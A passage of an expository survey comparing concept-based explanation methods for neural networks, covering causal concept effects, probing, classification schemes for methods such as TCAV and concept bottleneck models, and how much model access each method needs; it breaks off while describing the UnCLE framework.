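# Comparing concept-based explanation methods for neural networks: model access, concept labels and representations

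## Concepts, counterfactuals and the effect of a concept on a prediction

A concept-based explanation of a neural network describes how a concept affects the network's output. A concept is a property that people can name and that can take different values in different inputs. For example, the concept might be food quality when a network predicts a diner's satisfaction from the text of a restaurant review, or the applicant's gender when a network grades job applications. The network receives words or pixels, with no separate input for the concept, so the concept can affect the output only through those words or pixels.

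Research on these explanations belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the study of how to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. The explained model is the network whose predictions need explaining. The explainer is the method that produces the explanation, and it can range from subtracting one average from another to using a second neural network.

### Pixels, words and concepts

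A classifier f takes an input x and returns a probability for each class. Cutting the network at one of its layers is often useful, and we can then write f = g∘h, meaning f(x) = g(h(x)). Here h turns the input into a list of numbers, the internal representation, and g turns those numbers into the output. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) cuts its text classifiers at the second-to-last layer, which leaves almost all of the computation in h and only a short final step in g. An explainer needs access to the inside of the network if it reads or alters h(x), but not if it only compares inputs with outputs.

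The oldest explanation methods score every word or pixel in the input by its contribution to the output. For images, these scores form a saliency map, which shows where the influential pixels are, but the reader has to work out which property of that region matters.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment using images of an object, such as a cab or a cucumber, with a caption at the bottom. By varying the noise in the pictures and captions, the experimenters produced some models that relied only on the object and others that relied only on the caption. Fifty people then judged which of the two a model relied on. Only 52% were right when given saliency maps, which is about chance, while almost everyone was right when given scores for the two concepts. The test suits concept scores because the experimenters knew both candidate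 answers beforehand and could supply them as concepts. The result carries over less easily to cases where nobody has thought of the concept that matters.

Concepts are also harder to manipulate than pixels. An image has millions of pixels and far fewer concepts, but altering a pixel takes no effort. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* that altering a concept requires a process that can generate a new image.

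Formal definitions of a concept vary. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that gives each input a number from 0 (the concept is absent) to 1 (it is fully present). Work on text often uses named values instead. For example, the value for food in a review can be positive, negative or unknown, where unknown means that the review does not mention food. A concept label records the concept's value in a particular input, and may come from a person or from a classifier that predicts it.

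Many explainers are post-hoc, meaning they work on a model that has already been trained. The alternative is to build the network around concepts from the start, as in a concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts first and computes its output from those predictions. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) say an advantage of post-hoc methods is that developers can pursue performance without worrying about explanation at the same time. Yeh and colleagues note that built-in concepts don't help explain an arbitrary model that already exists.

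Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why a particular applicant got a low grade. A global explanation describes how a concept affects the model's behaviour across a class of inputs or all inputs, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy the model. The two can disagree, because a concept that has little effect overall may still have determined a single prediction.

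### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" has two senses in this literature, and Bjøru and colleagues warn against confusing them. In causal inference, a counterfactual is what would have happened had one thing been different. In much of explainable AI, a "counterfactual explanation" is an input similar to the original that receives a different prediction.

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews, uses the example "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." In the causal sense, a counterfactual input for food is the review as it would have read had the food been bad: "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." One changes the concept first, and the classifier's response may be large or nil. To explain the prediction in the other sense, one starts from the response and searches for a similar text that the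 classifier puts in another class. The search might end at a review with a friendly waiter, or at one in which a single odd word has changed the class. Yeh and colleagues point out the similarity to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a model's prediction. "Contrastive explanation" is the less ambiguous name for the result of such a search.

A contrastive explanation can show a rejected applicant what would have led to acceptance. It does not measure how much a given concept matters, because the search that produces the explanation is not constrained to change only one concept.

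### A causal graph for a restaurant review

Measuring how much a concept affects a prediction requires assumptions about what causes what. Researchers usually write these assumptions as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects and never form a loop. In Abraham and colleagues' graph, the circumstances of a restaurant visit influence four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. The circumstances and the concepts shape the text of the review, and the classifier turns the text into an output.

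The last arrow in this graph runs from the text to the classifier's output, and anyone with the classifier can compute that output for any text. The earlier arrows are harder to model because nobody knows exactly how a diner's opinion of the food becomes a sentence. Goyal and colleagues make the same distinction for images. Most of the difficulty in measuring a concept's effect comes from the part of the graph before the input.

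An intervention, written do(C = c′), sets a concept C to a chosen value c′ and cuts the arrows leading into C in the causal graph. Goyal and colleagues give the example of bicycle photographs that often also contain cars. Editing the cars out and observing the model's output for "bicycle" is an intervention, whereas sorting the photographs by whether they contain cars is not, because the two groups may also differ in their streets, lighting and other features.

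If the restaurant graph also contained price level, and expensive restaurants tended to have both better food and better ambiance, price would be a confounder for the effect of food. Ambiance affects the output separately from food, so when good food and good ambiance occur together, their effects are easy to confuse. If diners who sent back a bad dish got worse service for the rest of the evening, service would be a mediator, a factor through which food has part of its effect.

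A counterfactual input with bad food should keep the price level and decor unchanged. Keeping the service fixed as well gives the direct effect of food on the prediction, while letting the service change with the food gives the total effect. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar medical example, in which a classifier predicts a disease from a patient's account of symptoms and a bad cough can cause a sore throat. To find the direct effect of the cough on the predicted disease, one makes the cough milder and keeps the sore throat. To find the total effect, one also lets the throat improve if the milder cough would cause it to.

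Published definitions differ on whether changing one concept should also change the concepts it influences. Goyal and colleagues change one concept and hold the others fixed, but acknowledge that this can fail when some concepts are mutually exclusive. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) let the change propagate through the causal graph, so mediators change too. The two definitions are equivalent when no concept influences another, as in the four-concept restaurant graph. They may differ for gender in a CV, because gender may have influenced the career that the CV describes.

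### The individual and the average concept effect

Let x be a review that a diner wrote in circumstances u, with concept C at value c, and let the concept change be a switch from c to c′. The individual concept effect, for which the papers use the abbreviation ICaCE (individual causal concept effect), is

ICaCE = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u ] − f(x)

E is the expected value, here an average over the texts that the same diner might have written about the same evening if C had been c′. If we use one counterfactual input x′ in place of all those texts, the effect is f(x′) − f(x).

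Suppose the classifier has three classes and the lobster review's opinion of the food changes from positive to negative. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent lobster (original) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Terrible lobster (counterfactual input) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Individual concept effect | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

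The effect is the vector (0.4, −0.2, −0.2). Its entries add up to zero because each row of probabilities adds up to one. Changing the food raised the probability of "negative" by 0.4 and lowered the probability of each of the other two classes by 0.2.

This is an effect on the classifier, and it may differ from the effect on people. In Abraham and colleagues' version of the example, the original review has an overall rating of four stars out of five, and the review with terrible lobster has two. A classifier's prediction might change by more than that or hardly at all, and a correct explanation of the classifier has to report the actual change.

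The average concept effect, CaCE for short, is the older notion. Goyal and colleagues introduced it for images, and in the present notation it reads

CaCE = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ]

To estimate the average effect, one makes two versions of each of many reviews, one with C at c′ and one with C at c, and averages the differences in output. If a second review mentions the food only in passing and the concept's effect on the output is (0.1, 0, −0.1), the average over the two reviews is (0.25, −0.1, −0.15). Averaging loses information, since a concept that raises the output on half of the inputs and lowers it equally on the other half has an average effect of zero.

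Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to predict a review's rating from one to five stars. Changing the review's description of the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and the same change for service raised it by 1.42. These changes raised the ratings that people gave by 1.84 and 0.98 stars. Food therefore affected the model's predictions about as much as it affected people's ratings, while service affected the predictions more.

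Because of confounding, the difference in average output between reviews with good food and reviews with bad food can differ from the concept effect of food, which requires interventions. In another invented example, a classifier ignores food and gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 when the decor is good and 0.4 when it is bad. Suppose 80% of the reviews with good food describe good decor, against 30% of those with bad food. The average output is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 for reviews with good food and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52 for reviews with bad food. The difference is 0.20, although the concept effect of food is zero.

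Concept-based explanation methods can give a high score to a concept that has no effect on the prediction. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and its prediction stayed the same when the researchers changed only the colour of a bar. The average concept effect of colour was therefore zero. Yet TCAV, a widely used method that measures how the output responds when the internal representation shifts in a concept's direction, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. When the colours were evenly balanced between the classes, TCAV gave colour a score of zero, which suggests that the correlation in the data caused the error. The researchers used toy images because they allow an exact intervention.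 Such an error would be difficult to notice in natural photographs, where the true effect is much harder to measure.

### Information that a network holds without using it

A network's internal representation can encode a concept that the rest of the network does not use. Suppose the invented classifier that ignores food has an internal representation h(x) made up of two numbers, one for food and one for decor, and g uses only the decor number. Anyone can read the food rating from h(x) without error, but changing the food does not change the output.

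The standard way to find out what a representation encodes is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from h(x). Kůr and colleagues class this work as concept detection, which tests only whether the representation retains information about the concept. High accuracy shows that it does, but according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, some of that information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later step.

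Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every main verb in the training data was in the past tense, so the concept of tense carried no information about the answer. Probes could still tell past from present in new sentences 78 to 83% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This was within about two points of the result for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with, since probe accuracy was only 60 to 63% in networks that started with random ones.

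Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information from a network to see how its predictions changed. A probe on BERT's final representation could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. They then deleted every direction in the representation that a linear probe could use to identify phrase beginnings. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was 94.0% before the deletion and 94.2% after it. Deleting information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Accuracy started high because BERT could see the words it was predicting. When the words were hidden, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point after deleting information about phrase beginnings and by almost 24 points after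 deleting information about parts of speech.

Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the damage caused by deletion, though six is a small sample for estimating a correlation. The deletion also came late in the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier. If so, the finding holds for g, the part after the cut, but not for the whole of f.

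There is similar evidence for truth, a concept that matters to safety. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) examined a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from a language model's internal representation. They broke the probe's direction down into simpler features and switched off groups of them. The features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that influenced the model's answers. Taking into account how the features activated on actual inputs identified considerably more of the influential ones, but distinguishing these from the rest still required an intervention.

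A failed probe is in one way more informative than a successful one, because g cannot be using a concept if h(x) contains no information about it. But a linear probe detects only information that a weighted sum can extract, and g may be able to use information that is encoded nonlinearly.

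## Schemes for classifying the methods

Several surveys classify the dozens of published methods for explaining neural networks through concepts. Some surveys group the methods by what a user needs before starting, such as concept labels or permission to retrain the network. Others group them by how they work, for instance by whether they look for a concept in one neuron or in a whole layer.

Three very different methods make useful test cases for these schemes. TCAV relies on concept directions, and the concept bottleneck model has its concepts built in. The third, which Gat and colleagues use, has a large language model (LLM) rewrite an input so that one concept changes, then compares the explained model's outputs on the two versions.

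### What the user already has

*Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) reviews papers from 2017 to July 2023 and sorts the methods into nine categories. A user picks a category by answering at most three questions, starting with whether the model can be modified and whether a dataset with annotated concepts exists.

| Can the user modify the model? | Are there annotated concepts? | Category | What sets it apart |
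|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Class-concept relationship | Relates concepts to output classes |
| No | Yes | Node-concept association | Assigns concepts to units inside the network |
| No | No | Post-hoc unsupervised | Extracts concepts from the data automatically |
| Yes | Yes, in the task's own dataset | Joint training | Learns concepts and task together |
| Yes | Yes, in a separate dataset | Concept instillation | Adds concepts to a network after ordinary training |
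| Yes | No | Concept basis | Uses clusters of similar samples as concepts |
| Yes | No | Prototype-based | Uses training examples, or parts of them, as concepts |
| Yes | For a few concepts | Hybrid | Combines annotated and extracted concepts |
| Yes | No, but another model can create them | Generative | Usually takes concepts from text descriptions |

These categories differ in the kind of concept they use. In a bird classifier, a symbolic concept is an attribute that people define in advance, such as "beak". An unsupervised method might find a cluster of green birds, which a person must then interpret. A prototype could be the hooked beak in a particular training image, and a textual concept could be a phrase about bright feathers in a description of parrots.

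The first question does not sharply separate post-hoc methods from models with built-in concepts. Concept instillation, for example, takes a trained network and changes one of its layers to represent concepts. Poeta and colleagues class the result as explainable by design, which makes sense for the modified network. The original network may behave differently, so explanations of the modified one may not apply to it.

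The categories also do not show whether a method separates a concept from others that occur with it. In their comparison of post-hoc methods, Poeta and colleagues give identical entries to TCAV and the average concept effect of Goyal and colleagues. Both use symbolic concepts, relate them to classes, give global explanations and apply to image classifiers. Yet the two methods produced opposite results for colour in the experiment with coloured bars. Poeta and colleagues do distinguish in their text between methods that analyse representations and those that estimate a causal effect, but a user who follows only the three questions would miss this difference.

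Another omission is the user's level of access to the model. A user who cannot modify a model may be able to read its weights, or may see only its outputs. TCAV can be used only in the first case.

### Where the concept is in the network

*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) divides methods by the part of the network they connect to a concept. Neuron-level methods connect a concept to a single neuron or, in an image network, a single filter. Layer-level methods connect it to the combined activity of a layer.

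Lee and colleagues further divide neuron-level methods into those that look for evidence of similarity and those that look for evidence of causation. Network dissection, a similarity method, compares the image regions where a filter is active with the regions that people have marked as a concept, such as a head. It divides the area of their overlap by the area of their union, both summed over the whole dataset, and assigns the concept to the filter if the ratio is high enough. Causal methods may change the input and measure the neuron's response, or change the neuron and measure the effect on the output.

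TCAV and probing are both layer-level methods. For each concept, TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate examples with the concept from examples without it, whereas a probe often classifies examples into several categories, such as parts of speech. The two methods are built similarly, but TCAV also measures how sensitive the model's output is to the concept.

Concept bottleneck models are hard to place in this division. Lee and colleagues put them at the layer level, even though each concept has its own neuron, because their neuron-level category covers only concepts found in networks that have already been trained. In a bottleneck model, the designers assign concepts to neurons in advance. The division therefore mixes two criteria, which are how many neurons carry a concept and whether researchers found the concept in a trained network or built it in.

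*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) applies a related approach to computer vision, looking for globally valid associations between human concepts and a network's internals. A globally valid association must hold across inputs, so a direction that matches "beard" in one photograph but not in others would not qualify. Someone assessing a vision system's safety can use such an association to find where the network represents a property that matters. But an association alone does not establish that later layers use the concept, as BERT's unused information about phrase boundaries illustrated.

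Both schemes assume that the explanation method examines the network's internals. However, an LLM-generated counterfactual can explain a prediction without identifying any neuron, layer or direction. It fits the neuron-level scheme only if a researcher uses the rewritten text to test how a particular neuron responds.

### What a concept means and how a network detects it

For concept bottleneck models the location of each concept is known, so a scheme can go into more detail about how the concept got there. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, reviewed more than 100 papers on these models and divided their design choices among four modules:

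- The input module covers the type of data and the encoder that turns it into an internal representation.
- The concept module covers the source of the concepts and the values that the model gives them.
- The output module covers the task and the predictor that computes the answer from the concepts.
- The training module covers whether the encoder and the predictor learn jointly, one after the other or independently.

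In this scheme, the original concept bottleneck model takes images, encodes them with a convolutional network, gives each concept a continuous value and computes the output with a linear predictor. Its developers tried all three ways of training it. More than 80% of the papers in the review use only images, so the typical design choices may be weak evidence of what works for text.

Within the concept module, Knab and colleagues separate semantics from grounding. Semantics determines which concepts the model uses and what they mean, while grounding connects each concept to patterns in the input. In the original model, human labels supply both. Some newer models get the list of concepts from an LLM and detect those concepts with a separate vision-language model, which compares images with text. Other models first find recurring patterns in the data and then have a person or an LLM name them.

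A bottleneck model can have sound semantics and poor grounding. Suppose its designers choose "outdoors" as a concept for recognising rooms, and the encoder learns to detect grass because most outdoor photographs contain some. The name is sensible and the concept predictions are mostly right, but a photograph of a paved courtyard will get a low value for "outdoors". Someone reading the explanation would see the concept's name and have no reason to suspect that the encoder is detecting grass.

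The distinction is just as useful for methods that Knab and colleagues do not classify. With TCAV, the user decides what a concept means, but the example images determine the direction that represents it. Poeta and colleagues describe an experiment that used different image datasets to derive directions for concepts with the same names. The concepts' grounding changed almost completely between datasets. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.27 for "ceiling", 0.01 for "bag" and −0.02 for "rock", and averaged less than 0.1.

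Knab and colleagues' scheme describes how a model goes from an input to concepts and from concepts to an output, but not what would happen if a concept changed in the world and altered the input. For example, a user can set a bottleneck model's value for "bed" to zero and observe the new prediction, but removing the bed from the room might also change the model's values for "pillow" and "lamp".

### What kind of causal claim the explanation makes

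The classification by Bjøru and colleagues centers on the effect of changes in the world. They first developed their framework to sort explanation methods by level of causal abstraction. Bjøru's thesis, *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI*, distinguishes two kinds of causal method. Internally causal methods measure the direct effect of input features on the output. For example, one could delete the word "rude" from a review and recompute the predicted rating. Externally causal methods measure the indirect effect of real-world concepts, which change the output by first changing the input. A further class, observational methods, relies on associations.

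In Bjøru and colleagues' framework, an externally causal explanation requires the model being explained, a way to turn concept values into inputs, and a causal model of how the concepts influence one another. The last two are additional sources of error, so a higher level of causal abstraction does not by itself make an explanation more accurate.

The choice of concepts also affects the result. If a classifier judges from a photograph whether a person is young, and "young" is the only concept in the causal model, its whole effect on the output counts as direct. Adding grey hair and glasses as concepts makes part of that effect indirect. If the list included every visible sign of age, the direct effect would be zero. The total effect would be the same in all three cases. Two explainers that hold other concepts fixed can therefore report different effects for the same classifier just because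 their lists of concepts differ.

Bjøru and colleagues studied a classifier of attractiveness and found a moderate difference between the effect of changing one concept alone and the effect when that change could also alter other concepts. They generated altered photographs of young women without makeup whom the classifier had labelled unattractive. Adding makeup alone changed the label with probability 0.353. The probability rose to 0.410 when, following their causal model, makeup could also affect the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows.

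Bjøru and colleagues also compared their results with TCAV. For women whom the classifier had labelled unattractive, TCAV gave arched eyebrows a score of 0.995, meaning that a small shift in the concept's direction raised the score for "attractive" in almost every image. But in generated photographs of young women, adding arched eyebrows changed the label with probability 0.034, and removing them changed it with probability 0.085. These numbers measure different things, since a small rise in a score need not change a label, but the two methods still give conflicting results on whether arched eyebrows make the label "attractive" more likely. They suggest that TCAV may have picked up correlated concepts, because it learns its directions from unaltered photographs. Flaws in the generated images could also have contributed.

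TCAV is hard to place in this scheme. It learns a concept's direction from associations, which makes it observational, but then calculates the effect of a small change to the internal representation. That calculation describes a causal property of the network, though it is doubtful that the direction represents only the named concept.

### Seven methods in one table

Abraham and colleagues compared explainers by what they require and what they attempt, in a table that covers seven methods for text classifiers:

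- Approx, the authors' baseline, is a form of matching: it replaces the counterfactual input with a real review that has the desired concept values.
- CONEXP subtracts the average output for inputs with the current concept value from the average for inputs with the target value.
- S-Learner trains a simple model to predict the explained model's output from concept values.
- TCAV measures sensitivity to a concept direction.
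- ConceptSHAP divides the credit for a prediction among a set of concepts.
- INLP erases a concept from the internal representation by repeatedly deleting the directions that linear classifiers use to detect it.
- CausaLM trains another version of the network whose representation lacks the concept.

| Method | Explainer | Access to explained model | Concept labels needed at test time | Counterfactual representation | Confounder control |
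|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | None | None | All concepts* | No | No |
| CONEXP | None | None | c and c′ | No | No |
| S-Learner | Linear | None | All concepts* | No | Yes |
| TCAV | Linear | Weights | None | No | No |
| ConceptSHAP | Linear | Weights | None | No | No |
| INLP | Linear | Weights | None | Yes | No |
| CausaLM | Explained model | Training regime | None | Yes | Yes |

*In the experiments, a classifier predicted these labels.

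The "explainer" column gives the complexity of any model that the method itself uses. In the last row, "explained model" means that CausaLM's explainer is as complex as the network it explains. Access is what the method needs from the explained model beyond running it and seeing its outputs. The labels column lists the concept values that the method must be given when it explains a particular input. A method has a counterfactual representation if it approximates the internal representation that the input would have had after the concept change. Confounder control means that the method is designed to limit the influence of other, correlated concepts.

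The labels column covers only what a method needs when someone requests an explanation. A method marked "None" may still need labelled examples beforehand, as TCAV does to find its directions. The column also combines the current value c, which a person or classifier has to determine from the input, with the target value c′, which the user chooses. TCAV takes neither, so it gives the same answer whether the user wants to know about changing good food to bad food or to no mention of food. INLP and CausaLM can estimate only the effect of removing a concept, which corresponds to the value "unknown". These methods need no labels when an explanation is requested partly because they answer a narrower range of questions.

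The entries for Approx are debatable. It searches for a review that has the target value for food and the same values as the original for service, ambiance and noise. If the predicted labels are correct, this holds the other three concepts fixed, which is what confounder control is meant to achieve. Approx does not control for anything outside the four concepts, such as the length of the review or the type of restaurant, but S-Learner, which gets a "yes", also uses only the four concept values.

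### Whether the columns are independent

In the table, whether a method needs access determines whether it needs labels. The three methods that need no access all need labels at test time, and the four that need access need no labels. If the three methods that need labels were chosen at random from the seven, the chance that they would be the three without access is 1 in 35. However, the seven methods were picked by hand, not sampled at random, so the pattern may not hold across the field.

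The pattern arises because an explainer needs information about the concept, which it can get from labels or from the network's internal representation. But a method could use both sources or neither. Abraham and colleagues suggest that INLP could be extended to use test-time labels and the direction of the concept change, which would combine labels with access to the representation. LLM-generated counterfactuals can work with neither. Without first labelling a review, a user can ask an LLM to rewrite it so that it describes the food as terrible, because the LLM can infer the current opinion from the text.

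Confounder control is much less closely related to the other columns. S-Learner has it without needing model access, and CausaLM has it but does need access. It also varies separately from counterfactual representation. INLP has only the representation, S-Learner has only the control, CausaLM has both and TCAV has neither. The amount of access a method needs therefore does not show whether it separates a concept from correlated ones.

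The methods classified as using counterfactual representations all have access to the model's internals, but only those that edit a representation directly need it. Rewriting a review also produces a counterfactual representation when the explained model processes the new text, and the user doesn't have to see that representation.

The overlap between model access and concept labels matters when the table is used to interpret a benchmark, because if methods without access do better, their labels could be the reason. Abraham and colleagues attribute the advantage of Approx and S-Learner over several other methods to the extra information those two methods receive at test time. Separating the effects of access and labels would require testing methods that combine both or use neither.

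### The same three methods in every scheme

The next table classifies the three test cases under all six schemes. Where a scheme was not designed for a method, the entry extends the scheme's definitions or explains why they do not apply.

| Scheme | TCAV | Concept bottleneck model | LLM-generated counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poeta and colleagues | Post-hoc, supervised, class-concept relationship | By design, supervised, joint training | Post-hoc, but no exact category without annotated concepts |
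| Lee and colleagues | Layer level | Layer level, with one neuron per concept | Outside the scheme |
| Schwalbe | Links a concept to a direction after training | Links a concept to a neuron by design | No link to the network's internals |
| Knab and colleagues | User chooses the concept; examples ground it | Labels supply semantics and grounding in the original version | User chooses the concept; the LLM's rewriting grounds it |
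| Bjøru and colleagues | Observational in how it finds the direction | Outside the scheme, because it is not post-hoc | Externally causal |
| Abraham and colleagues | Needs weights but no test-time labels; no confounder control | Not listed; needs control of training, but predicts its own concept values | Not listed; needs only outputs and a target value; control depends on what the LLM keeps fixed |

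Poeta and colleagues have a generative category for models with built-in concepts but not for post-hoc methods, so their categories leave out LLM-generated counterfactuals. If a user cannot modify the model and has no annotated concepts, the questions lead to methods that extract concepts automatically. But the user could still choose a concept by name and have an LLM generate counterfactuals for it.

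The schemes also group the three methods differently. Lee and colleagues put TCAV and the bottleneck model together because both represent concepts in a layer, while Poeta and colleagues separate them because only TCAV can explain an existing network. These groupings are compatible because they are based on different properties of the methods.

Which scheme is more helpful depends on the reader's purpose. Suppose an employer buys a system that grades CVs and can see only the grades. The access column rules out TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM, and Poeta and colleagues' first question rules out a bottleneck model. The employer can then check whether concept labels are available and whether the remaining methods control for correlated concepts. Knowing that TCAV is a layer-level method would not help the employer choose.

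Classifying methods by how they are built is more useful to a researcher trying to improve TCAV. TCAV, probing and INLP all train classifiers on internal representations, so a weakness in one may affect the others. Dependence on example datasets may be one such weakness. Poeta and colleagues report it for both TCAV and network dissection, which they place in different categories. Geiger (2025) connects a wider range of methods through the mathematics of causal abstraction, in which a simpler causal model describes a more detailed one. This framework covers concept erasure, steering (changing a network's behaviour by altering its internal representation) and sparse autoencoders, which break a representation down into simpler features. It makes their shared assumptions easier to compare, but someone who can see only a model's outputs cannot use any of these methods.

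## How much access to the model a method needs

An employer who sees only the grades that a system gives to CVs cannot calculate a gradient, but may be able to submit an edited CV and see whether the grade changes. An applicant with a single grade can do neither. Both would have the access level "None" in the table by Abraham and colleagues, because that column covers only access beyond the model's outputs, but the difference between them determines which explanations they can produce.

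### Five levels of access

Access depends partly on which inputs a user can get outputs for, and partly on how much of the computation the user can see or change. Five levels cover most cases:

- **Stored predictions:** the user has a fixed set of inputs with the model's output for each, and cannot get more.
- **Fresh queries:** the user can submit any input and see the output.
- **Output probabilities:** the user sees the probability of every class, where others see only the predicted class.
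- **Weights and gradients:** the user can read the internal representation h(x), alter it and calculate how the output responds to small changes in it.
- **Retraining:** the user can train the model further, or train another version of it.

These levels of access can't be strictly ranked. For example, a log of past predictions may include probabilities, while a service that accepts any query may return only a label.

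A user who sees only labels can miss an effect. When the lobster review's food changed from excellent to terrible, the invented classifier's most probable class went from neutral to negative, so this user would notice the change. If the new probabilities had been 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the label would have stayed neutral although the probability of "negative" had doubled. This is not a problem for measures that count label changes, as Bjøru and colleagues did for makeup.

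| Level | Who usually has it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stored predictions | A business with logs from a model it deploys, or an investigator who receives them | CONEXP, S-Learner, matching among the stored inputs |
| Fresh queries | An outside user of an API (a service that programs can query), or an auditor with minimal access | LLM-generated counterfactuals |
| Output probabilities | The developer, and API users or auditors if the developer provides them | Concept effects for every class, Causal Proxy Models |
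| Weights and gradients | The developer, an auditor whose contract includes them, or anyone if the weights are public | TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP |
| Retraining | The developer, or anyone with the weights and suitable data | CausaLM |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes three broader levels of access and who typically has each. A model's owner has white-box access, which includes the weights and training data. A business that deploys another company's model has grey-box access, which includes logs and prompts but not weights. A regulator who arrives after an incident has black-box access, which includes only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. The same party may have different access in different incidents.

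Other authors use the same words differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "grey-box access" to mean a partial view of the network's inner workings, such as neuron activations or sampling probabilities. An auditor whose contract promised "grey-box access" could not tell from that phrase whether they could run TCAV.

Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should have. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query the system. Queries give evidence about the particular system under audit, and the same test still works if the developer changes the architecture but keeps the same types of input and output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* considers this too little. It also describes an intermediate arrangement, de facto white-box access, in which auditors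 can run any computation on the system but cannot copy its parameters. That would be enough for TCAV, because the auditor could supply examples of a concept and receive the scores. "Weights" in Abraham and colleagues' table therefore means the ability to compute with the weights, with or without a copy of them.

### Explanations from stored predictions

CONEXP, short for conditional expectation, is the simplest of the methods. Goyal and colleagues introduced it as a baseline. The user sorts the stored inputs by the value of the concept, averages the model's outputs in two of the groups and subtracts:

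CONEXP(C, c, c′) = average of f(x) over inputs with C = c′ − average of f(x) over inputs with C = c

The result does not depend on the input that the user wants explained, so a review that describes the food at length gets the same estimate as one that mentions it in passing.

Confounding also distorts CONEXP. For the invented classifier that ignores food, CONEXP gives a food effect of 0.20 instead of zero. More stored reviews with the same correlation would not correct this error. A user who can query the classifier could submit two versions of a review that differ only in their comments on the food and see that the output stays the same.

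Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, developed a family of measures that also need only predictions and concept labels. Let the prediction y(x) be +1 if the model assigns the input to a class and −1 otherwise, and let c(x) be +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. The three measures are:

- the symmetric measure, which is the average of y(x)c(x) over all inputs
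- the class-conditioned measure, which is the average of c(x) over inputs that the model puts in the class
- the concept-conditioned measure, which is the average of y(x) over inputs that have the concept

Three axioms lead to this family of measures: each example contributes separately to the total, splitting an example into two identical ones with the same combined probability leaves the total unchanged, and an example contributes more when the prediction and the concept agree. Feng and colleagues interpret the class-conditioned measure as how necessary the concept is for the prediction, and the concept-conditioned measure as how sufficient it is.

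These measures are statistical versions of necessity and sufficiency, as another invented example shows. Suppose that 50 reviews praise the food and 50 criticise it, and that the decor is good in 40 of the first group and 15 of the second. A classifier predicts "positive" exactly when the decor is good. For food, the symmetric measure is 0.5, the class-conditioned measure is (40 − 15)/55 ≈ 0.45 and the concept-conditioned measure is (40 − 10)/50 = 0.6. All three are well above zero even though the classifier ignores food, because the axioms require the measures to count agreement between concept and prediction, and food agrees with the prediction through its correlation with decor.

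These measures apply to any kind of model. Feng and colleagues used them to compare a logistic regression with a random forest, which has no hidden layer to examine. They also used the model's own prediction where earlier methods had used the true answer. For example, whether an applicant later repaid a loan doesn't matter if the question is how the applicant's profession affects the model's loan decisions.

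CONEXP, S-Learner and the three measures all need the model's outputs. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu et al., 2022) includes a baseline that doesn't. It takes pairs of reviews that differ in one concept and averages the difference in people's ratings of them. For BERT, its estimates were about as accurate as those of a similar baseline that used the model's outputs, presumably because BERT had learned to rate reviews much as people do. But the baseline would produce the same estimates for a classifier that ignored what reviews said about food, so it describes people's ratings and explains the model only when the model's ratings match them.

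### Explanations from fresh queries

A user who can submit new inputs can change a concept in an input and see how the output changes. The simplest version compares the outputs for an original text and a single rewritten one. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) presents UnCLE, a framework that combines the results of many rewritings.

UnCLE builds on older methods that explain a prediction by altering words or patches of an image. One of these, LIME, hides random subsets of the words, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them. UnCLE keeps the fitting step but switches concepts on and off instead of words:

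1. A model extracts concepts from the input, such as "praises the food", "praises the decor" and "complains about the service".
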